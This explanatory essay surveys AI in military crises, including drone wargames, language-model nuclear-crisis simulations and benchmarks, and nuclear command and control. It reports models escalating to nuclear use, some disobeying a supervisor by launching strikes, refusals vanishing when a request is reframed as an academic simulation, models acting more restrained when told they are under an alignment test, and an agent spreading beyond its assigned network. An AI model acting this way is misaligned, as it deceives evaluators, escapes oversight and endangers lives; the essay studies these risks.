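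AI could produce more false warnings of attack. Machine-learning systems are least reliable in situations that are rare in their training data, and real attacks by major powers are extremely rare. Software that monitors a border might classify an unusual exercise as preparation for an invasion because its training data includes many ordinary exercises and no invasions.

States may agree about what a machine did but disagree about whether anyone intended it. Horowitz and Scharre point out that when a foreign drone fires, the other side has to guess whether the country's leaders meant it as a signal or it was an accident. Soldiers can create the same uncertainty. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and President Kennedy chose not to retaliate immediately. But Moscow could question its officers. A government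 whose drone has crashed into the sea may not know for weeks why it fired, so it may be unable to give a truthful explanation when one would help.

Because of this uncertainty, a government that expects aggression may assume that a malfunction was deliberate. A government may also dismiss a deliberate attack as a malfunction, either because it has been deceived or because it wants an excuse not to fight. That excuse would be useful in a crisis that neither side wants, but it also makes small attacks safer for a government that plans to deny them. The United States and China would struggle to tell malfunctions from deliberate attacks, because each has trouble interpreting the other's military signals even when people send them (NDU Press, 2023).

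### Pressure to delegate

A government may dislike all these risks and still hand decisions to machines because it thinks a rival will. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States would respond if competitors' machines could make decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Horowitz and Scharre expect this fear to affect testing too. A state that thinks its rival is about to deploy an autonomous weapon may cut short its own tests, and its hurried deployment may then lead the rival to hurry as well. A belief about the rival is enough to start this process, even when neither state has such a weapon.

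States also have reasons to show restraint. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a March 2026 article by Horowitz, argues that many predictions of disaster assume that states will act against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike limiting their own choices in a crisis. In an assessment of a possible Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects senior American officials to limit autonomous weapons because of the risk of escalation.

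Both arguments are probably right, but about different moments. Leaders have the strongest reasons to keep control before a war, when they still hope to avoid one. Once they are losing ships and jamming has cut the links to their drones, the drones may be useless unless they can operate autonomously. The riskiest period would be a crisis that one side already regards as the start of a war.

### Cyber operations

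The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover American cyber operations, and most of the other rules that govern them are secret. Pressure for speed is particularly strong in these operations. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The article argues that requiring a person to approve every response may ensure defeat against a rival that lets machines decide, and that this requirement is easier to drop in cyber operations because they endanger fewer lives than missiles do.

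These figures are a good reason to let software repair its owner's network, since repairs threaten nobody else, but a much weaker reason to let it counter-attack. Attackers commonly work through other people's computers, so a program that strikes back at the apparent source of an intrusion might disable a hospital's server in a third country. It might also disable a military network that the rival uses for both ordinary communications and warning of attack, and the rival could see this as the first step of an invasion.

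Intentions are especially hard to judge on a computer network. A spy and a saboteur may break into a power grid's computers in the same way, and the target can tell them apart only if the power fails. Lawfare makes the general point that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. If an AI agent spreads from the network it was sent to watch into one that controls air defences, its owner may consider this an error while the target considers it preparation for war. At a minimum, it would be sensible to require a person's approval for any action outside the defender's own network.

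### Can machines make a crisis safer?

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses this contrast to introduce "remote-controlled restraint", the idea that losing a drone should cause less anger and create less need to retaliate because no one dies.

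He tested this with 28 people with military experience, in seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as American military planners during a crisis between two fictional countries, Katunia and the US ally Dakastan. Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the team has 30 minutes to recommend a response. Lin-Greenberg assigned the teams at random, telling four that the aircraft was a Predator drone and three that it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died.

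In the games, all three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Their discussions were relaxed, but they still worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks. Among the teams that lost a crew, an army colonel declared that "the gloves are off", and two of the three teams wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

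The result is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three of the seven teams had been inclined to recommend strikes whichever aircraft was lost, random assignment would have given all three the crewed plane only one time in 35. The result is much weaker evidence of how often officers would show restraint. Even if half of all teams would recommend a strike after losing a drone, all four drone teams would decline about one time in 16.

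Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. This comparison helps separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of crew deaths, which the wargames had combined. However, all the participants in both studies were American, and elected leaders may respond differently from officers.

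Real events fit the theory reasonably well. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in June 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. In March 2023 a Russian aircraft collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and brought it down, but no military exchange followed.

Even if states show restraint each time they lose a drone, conflict may not become rarer overall. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that leaders might be more willing to shoot down drones because they expect little retaliation. UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023) warns that armed drones may also make governments more willing to use force by making it seem less risky. For example, if replacing crewed aircraft with drones cut the chance of a retaliatory strike after each shootdown from 60 to 10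 per cent, such strikes would be as frequent as before if shootdowns became six times as common.

A Predator also has a human pilot, at a distance, so Lin-Greenberg's study is evidence about what happens when a machine is attacked, not when a machine decides to fire. An uncrewed ship has one advantage in making that decision, because it has no crew to protect. The captain of the Vincennes had to decide within minutes whether an approaching aircraft would kill his sailors. An uncrewed ship could have let the aircraft come closer, risking only the ship itself. This advantage depends on the ship's orders, since an expensive ship told to defend itself may fire as early as a frightened crew would.

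Better information could also help prevent escalation. Drones that watch a border continuously, with software to search the video, can show that a neighbour's tanks are still in their barracks. They can also make a surprise attack less attractive, because it could be detected early. The same surveillance could worry a country whose security depends on hiding its missiles, though this concern applies mainly to nuclear missiles.

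### How much can wargames prove?

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. Such a signal fails if the other side doesn't see it, and a drone operating autonomously looks from the outside much like one under remote control.

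RAND rightly calls its report exploratory. A single game can show that a sequence of events is possible and how people reason their way into it, but not how likely it is. RAND's game also had no matching version with slower, human-controlled systems, so it can't show how much of the escalation was due to speed. Lin-Greenberg's games do include such a comparison, which makes them better evidence despite their small number.

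Players in any wargame know that nobody will die. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games give players a strong, unrealistic bias towards action, perhaps because people who set aside time to play don't want to sit and wait. This bias probably exaggerates escalation in every version of a game, so differences between versions are more trustworthy than the overall level. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games designed to simulate combat to answer political questions such as how to control escalation.

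No published experiment appears to have compared human-controlled and automatic retaliation in enough games to estimate the difference. Recent work has done little to fill this gap. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a wargame with long-range submarine drones around Taiwan, but its main findings concern where the drones would be militarily useful. League and Dawson had language models play three versions of a border crisis, and the models used nuclear weapons only after one side received an explicit goal of winning the dispute. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their only firm conclusion is that a game's design may produce the escalation that researchers attribute to its players.

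### Which remedies would help?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In the naval example, a hotline would be useless in the five seconds between the first and second shots, but valuable in the hour that human control provides. It also works only if someone answers, and Shugart writes that China tends to treat military contacts as a reward for better American behaviour, so they lapse when relations are worst. American and Chinese military leaders spoke in December 2023 for the first time in over a year.

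An agreement on incidents can work faster because it settles in advance what ships and aircraft should do when they meet. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet ships. It reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in 1988. Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and Horowitz still recommended one in 2026.

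Such an agreement would have to focus on behaviour the other side can observe. Under a Cold War treaty on missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody has a comparable test for AI. A drone's owner could also replace its software the day after an inspection. But a frigate's crew can tell how close a drone comes, whether it shows the agreed lights and whether it answers on the agreed frequency. Lights indicating a drone's level of autonomy would be less useful, because a navy could easily display false ones.

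Shugart tested possible rules in a tabletop exercise with Stanford's Hoover Institution, set in a South China Sea crisis about six years in the future. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), the participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vessels even if China refuses. Predictable American drones would at least halve the number of fleets behaving confusingly. Shugart concedes that either side might suspend the rules in a serious crisis, partly because drones let governments respond without risking lives.

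Limits on automatic retaliation address the danger in the timeline most directly, but their wording matters. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that autonomous systems adopt a "shoot-second posture", firing only if fired upon. If every country did this, no autonomous system would start a fight. In the naval example, however, the frigate's attack on the drone was meant as self-defense, and the destroyer's reply could count as shooting second. A better rule would let software shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft but require a person's approval before firing at the ship that launched them. The drone would still be lost, but both governments would have their hour to decide how to respond. A navy may lose a ship, and perhaps the first salvo of a war, while it waits for approval, so navies would accept the rule most readily for uncrewed vessels.

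The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes a military version of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges extended after 2010. Software would automatically restrict what AI systems may do once fighting passed a set intensity. But no authority can halt two opposing navies the way an exchange can halt all its traders. A country that restricted only its own systems would be exposed if the other side kept firing, and an enemy that knew the threshold could trigger the restriction on purpose. The restriction would be safer if it left missile defences running and suspended only automatic attacks on ships, air bases and foreign networks.

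## How do language models behave in simulated crises?

No government is known to let a language model order an attack, but a model can summarise the intelligence, draft the options and recommend one before a leader sees anything. Limits on automatic attacks would not affect a model that only gives advice. If the model includes a nuclear threat in a list of four options, the leader still has the authority to reject the threat, but the model has influenced what people at the meeting discuss.

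In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) write that the US government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. Their example is a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Companies advertise similar uses. A screenshot from a 2023 Palantir promotional video, reproduced in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), shows a chat window next to aerial footage of a tank. Outsiders can't read what models tell real staff officers, so researchers test the models in invented crises.

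### What the 2024 studies established

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had one model at a time play all eight countries in a 14-day crisis. Each country chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat. All five escalated early on, even when the game began peacefully, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one not trained with human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the developer rewards the preferred ones.

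Two other studies from that year tested models of roughly the same generation. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) found that rewording a prompt, or running the same one again, changed the decisions.

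A 2025 follow-up tested 12 later models, including GPT-4o and o1. Fujimoto and Benz report that its results were similar, that some models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not prevent this. These studies showed that models can escalate without an obvious reason and that their answers are unstable, but they are weak evidence of how often current models would escalate this way.

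### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes much longer games between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

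On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal announcing what it would do and a private action that it carried out. The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them.

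Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The nuclear level began with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Only the model that had the accident was told it was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

At least one side made a nuclear signal in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of games. The table shows the number of games, out of 14, in which each model reached a given level or higher.

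| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strikes on cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use, but this figure is probably too high. The category includes a single strike on a military target and every action ranked above it. Two of those higher-ranked actions are threats: a demand for surrender with major cities targeted, and a final warning. A model that went straight to threatening cities would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons without firing any.

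All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence warned of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had often signalled more severe action than it took. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. An accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Gemini, its opponent, had predicted a conventional offensive.

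#### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2's behavior differed more than any other model's between games with and without a deadline. It reached the "tactical use" level in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Excluding the game against itself, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

The deadlines came with different stories, so they may not explain the whole change. One scenario with a deadline stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another stated that the models faced the destruction of their regime and that "all options must be considered". Models that used nuclear weapons in these games were therefore partly doing what the scenario text called for.

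The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a dispute over mining rights, in which nobody's survival was at stake. Whoever controlled more territory after 15 turns would get all the minerals. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and ordered a tactical nuclear strike, writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It won the game. But the winner-take-all rule may have mattered as much as the deadline, and separating their effects would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

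#### Nobody gave way

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to where they had been before the crisis, which models did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of moves.

This is Payne's most striking result, and the list of available actions doesn't explain it, because a model choosing at random would have made a concession more than a quarter of the time. The scoring probably explains much of it. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more severe action, in proportion to the difference in severity. A side that gained enough territory won. The game could also end in surrender, mutual destruction or a time limit, but not in a settlement that both sides preferred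 to fighting, so a side that made a concession lost territory and got nothing in return.

The rules also rewarded crossing the nuclear threshold, and the score did not account for deaths. A threat against cities had its full effect on territory only if a player had already escalated to tactical nuclear use. Payne included this rule to make empty threats less valuable, but it gave models a reason to fire a small nuclear weapon before threatening to use large ones.

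Still, the models behaved differently under the same incentives. Claude often threatened cities but never started an all-out war. When GPT-5.2 played itself, it went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suggests that training with human feedback gives GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that a deadline can overcome, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

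### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis or war, and the rest concern arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them.

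In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The researchers told each model that it was an adviser and asked it to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They put different countries into the same situation and sometimes added sentences that increased the pressure. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 responses.

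In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

#### Asking the same question again

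A model's five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Some disagreements were minor, such as between a conventional threat and conventional force. But for 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent model, with all five answers agreeing on 25 per cent of prompts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72 per cent. Gemini also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, which shows that a model can be consistent without being restrained.

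Variation between runs matters when an officer asks a model only once. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, then on average four out of five officers would not see that recommendation, and the fifth might treat it as the model's settled recommendation. Asking several times and reporting how the answers vary takes little effort, and would at least show a commander that the recommendation is unstable.

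#### The country and the wording

The models recommended nuclear options much more often to some states than to others. Averaged across the models, these options made up 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea, 20 per cent to Pakistan and just under 10 per cent to the United States. GLM recommended them to North Korea 55 per cent of the time and to the United States 13 per cent of the time.

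Jensen and colleagues rightly avoid calling this bias. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion, and a good adviser would take that into account. But a model may also be repeating English-language descriptions of North Korea. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen's group, which covered foreign policy more broadly, models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. A model may therefore favour force in general for one country and nuclear threats for another, and a single score for aggression would hide the difference.

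The added wording mattered less. In one version, the researchers wrote that the situation endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

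### Why the two studies differ

Payne found nuclear escalation in nearly every game, while Jensen and colleagues found that models almost never recommend nuclear use. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in almost half of games of that length.

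Payne's figures allow a rough comparison by move. At least 268 of his models' roughly 650 moves, or about two in five, were at the nuclear level. That is well above the benchmark's 8 to 23 per cent, but his category also includes milder steps, such as moving tactical weapons forward. His models made 28 moves at the level he calls tactical use, not counting any on the last turn of a game. Even if both players had also reached that level on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of moves.

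The remaining difference is probably due mostly to incentives. GPT-5.2 is a useful comparison because *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also tested it, in a third experiment that consists of a single decision. The model advises a nuclear-armed country in a conflict with a country that has no nuclear weapons. In the prompt, the nuclear-armed country's leaders expect to win, launching brings immediate victory, and retaliation is impossible. The prompt doesn't mention civilians.

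| GPT-5.2's task | What counted as success | Nuclear result |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a real country on one decision (Jensen and colleagues) | Nothing; there was no score | Threat in 15% of answers, use in less than 0.01% |
| Lead a fictional country, no deadline (Payne) | Gaining territory | "Tactical use" level in 1 of 6 games |
| Lead a fictional country, with a deadline (Payne) | Holding more territory when time ran out | "Tactical use" level in 8 of 8 games |
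| Advise a fictional country on the last move (Touchent) | Winning, with no possible retaliation | Launch in 93 to 100% of runs |

The same model went from almost never recommending a nuclear attack to nearly always recommending one. The tasks differ in many ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a goal, but the pattern fits League and Dawson's border crisis, where models used nuclear weapons only after one side received an explicit goal of winning. Asking how escalatory GPT-5.2 is makes little sense without specifying the goal it was given.

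Models also respond differently to the same incentives. When the attacking country in Touchent's game was already certain to win, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs. When the country would otherwise lose, Opus launched in 90 per cent and Sonnet in 97 per cent.

Touchent mainly tested whether the language used affects a model's decision. Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero when the whole prompt was in Japanese. In a further test, the prompt stayed in English but told the model which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. Telling Sonnet to write out its analysis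 in English also appears to have raised its rate from 40 to 93 per cent, though one would not expect such an instruction to affect a decision about war.

### Do fixed menus create escalation?

A list of options can push a model towards force if few of them are peaceful. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, four of the five options involve a threat or an attack. The options don't include private messages, consultation with allies or requests for more information, which a cautious adviser might suggest first.

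However, two of the benchmark's five options are nuclear, so a model answering at random would choose one 40 per cent of the time. Every model chose one far less often. In Payne's game, a third of the actions were at the nuclear level, and the models chose them more often than chance would predict. His models escalated more even though his game offered more ways to back down. This suggests that the available options matter less than the rewards attached to them.

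Jensen and colleagues tested their menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts and asking models what they would do instead. Models chose this option in 12 of 64 escalation answers, and more often in the other subjects. Most of their alternatives combined or qualified the listed options, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. Two experts reviewed 40 alternatives from across all subjects, and in 28 cases at least one of them matched the alternative to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the usual answer and four were more forceful. The menu may therefore exaggerate escalation slightly, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

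A game's rules can restrict a model's choices as much as a menu of actions does. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player strategy game in which newer models, including GPT-5.5, could win by conquest, nuclear attack or diplomacy. Under the first rules, all 18 matches ended in a nuclear victory. The designers then made several changes, including halving the strength of each player's base to make conquest easier, and nuclear victories fell to 28 of 36. The models still won mostly with nuclear weapons, but judging them on the first 18 matches alone would have meant blaming them for a result that the rules partly caused.

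Choosing from a list of options also differs from writing the list, which is what a staff officer usually needs. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 8 per cent of answers might include one in nearly every list it writes, because a complete list seems to require it. The benchmark could not measure this because it supplied the options.

### Does role-play predict advice to real officials?

There is good reason to doubt that Payne's simulated crises show how the models would behave outside them, because he gave each model a character to play. One leader was cautious and concerned about his image, while the other was unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. A model that makes reckless threats as the second leader may simply be playing the part well. Payne replies that the models switched sides between games and kept their distinctive habits in either role. That shows the character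 did not determine everything, but both characters were leaders in a Cold War confrontation, so the games did not test the models in a role such as a staff officer writing a memo.

Models may also respond to a simulated crisis as a game rather than as a real decision. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic simulation because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. These refusals offer little reassurance because they disappeared when the wording changed. Refusals were also extremely rare in the benchmark, which called the model an adviser and gave it a list of options.

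A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

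That sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The prompts varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The chance of success had the most influence on the answers of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was included, the number of civilian victims had the most influence for 12. Chupilkin found that this was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, with no clear overall increase in the weight given to civilian victims.

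The sentence is much blunter than what a careful evaluator would write, and it makes the desired answer easier to guess. The result still means that a defence ministry can't assume a model will be as restrained in a planning cell as it was in a test openly labelled as one, though it doesn't prove that models deceive their testers.

Role-play may therefore exaggerate aggression, while obvious safety tests may understate it. The benchmark is closer to real advice than Payne's game, because it asks an adviser about a named country and doesn't reward winning. But a commander's request would come with intelligence reports, earlier messages and often a goal, such as retaking an island by Friday. If goals and deadlines make models more aggressive, as they seem to have done with GPT-5.2, the benchmark could understate how aggressive a model's advice to a commander would be.

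Simple instructions can also push a model towards restraint. Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. The experiment used one model and ten runs for each condition, and it did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. If fewer than 50 words can make a model much less aggressive, another 50 could probably make it more so, and whoever writes the standing instructions for a planning tool may therefore influence its advice more than the officer who uses it.

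### Compared with whom?

Payne calls his models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, as no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But no humans played his game, so it can't show that models lack a restraint that humans have. People who knew that nobody would die, and that the more severe action gained territory, might also have used nuclear weapons.

Among these studies, the one from 2024 still has the most direct comparison between models and humans, but it used older models and included no nuclear weapons. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The wording in the original abstract, as Touchent quotes it, is weaker: the models' responses "can be more aggressive". Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so much that a useful comparison would need many of them. *Strategic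 Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland, also has no human comparison, but recommends making one by giving policy students or experts the same roles and the same eight actions.

Human answers would also help to interpret the inconsistency. Some variation is normal, since two generals may well disagree about a crisis. But one general asked the same question five times in an afternoon would presumably remember the first answer or explain a change of mind, whereas a model in a new conversation doesn't remember its earlier answers or explain why the new one differs.

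Measuring a model's advice, however accurately, does not show how people use it, a question Jensen and colleagues leave to future research. In the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, people sometimes followed wrong advice from an AI even though they could check it against a picture. Officials may have little evidence against which to check a fluent forecast of how Moscow or Beijing would respond to a threat. One way to measure the model's influence would be to give teams of officers the same crisis and intelligence, and randomly vary whether the model's list of options includes a nuclear threat. If teams that saw the threat listed chose it much more often than other teams thought of it themselves, the model would be influencing the decision despite having no authority to make it.

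## Who decides on nuclear use, and where could AI enter that decision?

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither advisers nor Congress can veto the order. But the president depends on hundreds of people and a great deal of equipment to learn whether an attack has begun and what the options are. AI could influence the decision at many points in that process without having any authority to launch.

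### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, inform leaders and transmit their orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for this, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

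Long before a crisis, the president issues general guidance on nuclear use, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, turns it into attack plans. AI could help its planners select targets and draft options. A president with ten minutes to decide would mostly choose from the options the planners had prepared.

Missiles launched from Russian silos would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine off the coast could take less than half as long. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within a minute or so, and ground radars should pick up the missiles several minutes later. The crews who run these sensors can report a launch and check whether the equipment is working, but they can't order a response. AI could help them tell missiles from forest fires, glare and satellite launches.

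Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, then state how confident they are that North America is under attack. AI could combine the sensor data with intelligence, such as reports that Russian leaders have gone to their bunkers, and calculate the probability of an attack.

If the threat seems real, the Pentagon's command centre connects the president with senior military and civilian advisers. The president can overrule them or decide before they have all joined the call. A president who wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them may have ten minutes or less. Shanahan notes that in other crises leaders may have days or weeks. A language model could summarise the warning, rank the options and predict how Moscow would respond to each.

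To order a nuclear strike, the president confirms their identity with codes from a card. The command centre then sends a coded message to the launch crews, who check that it is authentic. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers must act together, and a second centre normally has to agree. The officers may refuse an illegal order, but they have no way to judge whether the warning behind it was true, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. AI could detect intruders on the network that carries the message. It could also replace the crews, though there is no public evidence that any state has done this.

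It is hard to tell how much AI is already in this process. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear operations are a low priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although some work continues on protecting nuclear networks from cyberattack. But the head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast data streams (Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). These statements are compatible if the command uses AI mostly for intelligence and planning, which still affect what a president sees.

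Other countries distribute authority differently. Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff have command briefcases like the president's, and outsiders don't know whether a launch needs more than one briefcase. In China, authority lies with the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In India and Pakistan, it lies with committees led by their prime ministers. Britain's prime minister and France's president rely mainly on submarines that an enemy is unlikely to find, so they could wait for a nuclear explosion before deciding. Early-warning software therefore matters less to them than to the United States and Russia, which keep land-based missiles ready to launch on warning.

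Since 2022, North Korea's law has provided for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law doesn't specify whether officers with standing orders or a machine would launch the strike.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' control centre, judged it a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

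Petrov's reasoning is known mostly from interviews he gave after a retired general made the incident public in the 1990s. He said that he was never certain the alarm was false, but that he doubted it because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, distrusted the new system, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radars.

Petrov's job was to report warnings, not to launch missiles, so he had no button to press, contrary to the popular story that he saved the world by refusing to press one. By his own account, he telephoned his superiors and told them the warning was false, although Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that he chose not to report it up the chain of command. Nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had called it genuine. Russia's government said in 2006 that neither superpower would have launched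 on data from a single system. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but Soviet radars had detected nothing, which would have given the leaders a good reason to wait. But Soviet-American relations were extremely tense that month, and the leaders would have had only minutes to decide.

Petrov had evidence from outside the system he was checking, which many supervisors of military AI lack. If software had merged the satellite and radar data into a single probability of an attack, he might not have noticed that the two disagreed. But good software might have detected the disagreement and lowered the probability.

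### Why most alarms would be false

Petrov's doubts were also statistically sound. Almost every alarm from a very accurate warning system can be false if real attacks are rare enough.

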